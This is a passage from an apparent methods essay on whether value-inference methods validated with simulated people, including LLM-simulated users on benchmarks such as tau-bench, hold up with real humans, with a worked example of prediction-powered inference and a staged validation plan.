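Agent-based modellers often face equifinality, where different rules can produce the same overall pattern. For example, in Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, simulated households move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and segregated districts appear even when every household would be content in a mixed one. Wu and colleagues cite the model as evidence that simple rules can explain a social pattern without reproducing any particular city. But a real city could also become segregated through differences in income or discrimination by landlords, so a map of the city doesn't show what its residents value.

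The commuters' routes are just as ambiguous. Suppose 40% of a city takes route A, 40% takes B and 20% takes C. The commuters could have fixed weights and take the best route, they could have picked a route years ago and never reconsidered, or they could copy their neighbours. Further observations would help to separate these explanations:

| Observation | Fixed weights | Habit | Copying neighbours |
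|---|---|---|---|
| 40% take A, 40% take B and 20% take C | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Some people change route when nothing about the roads has changed | No | No | Expected |
| Neighbours take the same route more often than strangers do | Only if they have similar values | Only by coincidence | Expected |
| A small toll on A moves some of its users to B at once | Expected | No | Only after someone else moves |

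Pattern-oriented modelling means checking a model against several patterns at once. If a wrong rule has a one-in-three chance of matching any given pattern, it has only about a 1% chance of matching four, provided the patterns are independent and researchers did not use them to fit the model. The share of commuters on each route and the number of cars on each road, for example, are almost the same pattern, so matching both adds little evidence.

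The Swiss study uses a second pattern when it compares the groups with trip purpose. A third pattern could be how the same passengers' choices change after a fare increase.

### Do the best methods in simulation stay the best with people?

A simulation can give the wrong score for every method and still rank the methods correctly. If two methods score 70% and 66% in simulation and both lose 10 points with real people, the first still scores higher. Most of the recent evidence comes from tests of AI assistants and search engines, where language models often simulate the users.

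In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated customer. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people from four countries take the customer's place. The agent's average success rate was similar with simulated customers (50%) and Americans (45.2%), but at each level of difficulty the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers.

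Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers measured difficulty. They ran each task only five times in simulation, and a task with a true success rate of 13% would fail all five runs about half the time. So some of the tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked.

Changing the language model that played the customer also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, more than twice the gap between the two methods in the example above. Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. A developer who relied on the simulation could therefore spend time on the wrong problems.

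*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on the same benchmark, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and gave more information at once. However, both studies measured success with one agent at a time, so they show that simulated scores can be wrong, but not that simulation would change how agents rank.

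Other studies do compare rankings. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 14 search systems with a simulated user and compared the result with a ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked the opposite way, was 0.65, so the two rankings agreed on about 82% of pairs. Among the six systems closest in quality, tau was only 0.33 on data from 2023 (agreement on 10 of 15 pairs) but 0.87 on data from 2024 (14 of 15). *SimEval-IR* (2026) found a similar pattern with ten search systems. The best system stayed the same whichever simulator the researchers left out, but the order of those in the middle changed. Both studies used judgements about which documents were relevant as their reference, not the satisfaction of ordinary users.

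*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models respond to people's emotions. Two simulators ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but their rankings correlated less with a ranking by human judges (0.82 and 0.70), and a few models moved several places. Agreement between simulators can therefore make a ranking look more reliable than it is.

The evidence closest to value inference comes from an older paper, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), which studied methods that learn from demonstrations. In these methods, one network estimates the probability D that an action came from the demonstrator, and a policy earns a reward calculated from D. The researchers trained more than 500,000 agents to compare formulas for this reward, among other design choices. The best formula was ln D − ln(1 − D) when trained programs supplied the demonstrations,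 but −ln(1 − D) was better when people did. Anyone who tested only on artificial demonstrations would therefore have picked the wrong formula for human ones, although the human data covered just two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand.

These results suggest that simulations are fairly good at separating strong methods from weak ones but much less reliable at ranking methods that perform similarly. None of the studies ranks methods that infer value systems, so SVSL-P's lead over PbMORL among simulated firefighters may or may not hold for real people.

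*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2025) proves that replacing people with simulated personas is equivalent to moving a test to another population, such as from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold. The method must receive only an overall score, and that score must depend only on what the method submits, not on which method submitted it. Even then, methods may rank differently in the two cities. The first condition rules out most value inference, because a method can't infer each person's weights without that person's answers.

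### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) criticises researchers who treat simulated and human answers as interchangeable after finding that they look similar. Such similarity can't rule out systematic bias in the unchecked answers. As an alternative, the paper discusses collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones, for example through prediction-powered inference. Studies that plan from the start to combine human and simulated participants are called mixed-subjects designs.

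Suppose a city has profiles of 10,000 commuters and wants to know how many would use a new bus. A language model plays all 10,000, and 70% of the simulated commuters say yes. Researchers then ask 200 of the real commuters, chosen at random, and compare their answers with those of their simulated counterparts:

| | Simulation says yes | Simulation says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 94 | 6 | 100 |
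| Person says no | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

Simply adding the 200 human answers to the 10,000 simulated ones would give 69.6%, with a margin of error below 1 point. That figure is precise but badly wrong, since only half of the people said yes. Prediction-powered inference instead computes:

corrected estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the sample)

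With λ at 1, this gives 50% + (70% − 68%) = 52%. The simulation's bias cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. The remaining 2-point difference between them suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few likely bus users.

The number λ sets the weight given to the simulated answers. At 0, the researchers use only the human answers, and the standard error is 3.5 points. At 1, it is 3.3 points. It is lowest, at 2.9 points, when λ is about 0.6. A survey of about 290 people would be equally precise, so adding the 10,000 simulated commuters improves precision as much as surveying about 90 more real ones.

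The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. In this example, the correlation between human and simulated answers is 0.56. If it were 0.20, the average in the study of digital twins, the simulation would improve the estimate only as much as about 8 extra people would. Setting λ to 1 would then make the estimate worse, raising the standard error to about 4.4 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* similarly warns that the gains may be modest when behaviour varies a lot.

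The correction relies on several assumptions:

- The 200 people are a random sample of the population. If only bus enthusiasts reply, the corrected estimate will have the same bias as their answers.
- The researchers use the same model and prompts for everyone, and the model has not seen the sampled people's answers. Otherwise it would seem more accurate in the sample than it is elsewhere.
- The human answers measure the right thing. If people say they would take the bus and then drive, the method gives a better estimate of what people say.

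The correction also applies only to the quantity the researchers checked. A group that makes up 5% of the population would supply about ten of the 200 people, too few to correct that group's average reliably.

Researchers can correct fitted weights in a similar way to estimate the weights that the method would infer if everyone in the city answered. If the method's model of how people choose is wrong, those weights will be wrong too, however many people take part.

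*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: researchers should use simulated estimates only after the estimates pass a test against human data. The rule includes an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an error they can accept, such as 5 points, and then must show that the real error is smaller. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because researchers would rarely find one with a very small human sample. The rule covers averages and differences between averages, not the distribution of individual answers.

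### From simulation to use

Different claims need different tests. A reasonable sequence starts with the cheapest:

| Test | What success would support |
|---|---|
| Simulated agents that match the method's assumptions | The method can recover values from this amount of data |
| Simulated agents that break the assumptions one at a time | It tolerates these departures up to a measured degree |
| Human choices, with some held back and strong baselines | It predicts what similar people choose in similar situations |
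| Asking the same people again, and asking about their values in other ways | The inferred weights are stable and agree with other evidence |
| Predictions published before the options change | It predicts how these people respond to this kind of change |
| A limited trial of the intended use | It is useful for this purpose and for the groups in the trial |

The fourth test in the table comes closest to showing that a method has found someone's true weights, though none of the tests would show this. If a passenger's inferred weights imply that avoiding a change of train is worth 10 francs, researchers can offer the passenger a direct train at various surcharges and see whether the passenger stops choosing it at about 10 francs. Agreement would show that the weights describe a real trade-off, even if nothing in the passenger's head corresponds to a weight.

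How much testing researchers need to do depends on how the results will be used. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that the depth of validation in social simulations should match the research question. A planner who wants to forecast traffic after a toll needs the fifth test but may not care whether the weights are stable for each person. An assistant that books journeys for someone needs the fourth and sixth tests, because it acts on one person's values.

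For the human stages, Zhou and colleagues, who studied simulated customers, suggest comparing many systems in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain. They recommend that researchers report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same, and that they use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a different set to test it.

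When a method fails with people, researchers can return to simulation to look for the cause. They can add one suspected cause at a time to the simulated agents, such as a different grounding or weights that change with the purpose of the trip, and see which one reproduces the failure.

Researchers could next test the Swiss result without new data by fitting the value systems to seven of each passenger's nine choices and predicting the other two. The three groups would have to predict those two choices better than a single value system, a logit model, and groups based on passengers' stated reasons for travelling.
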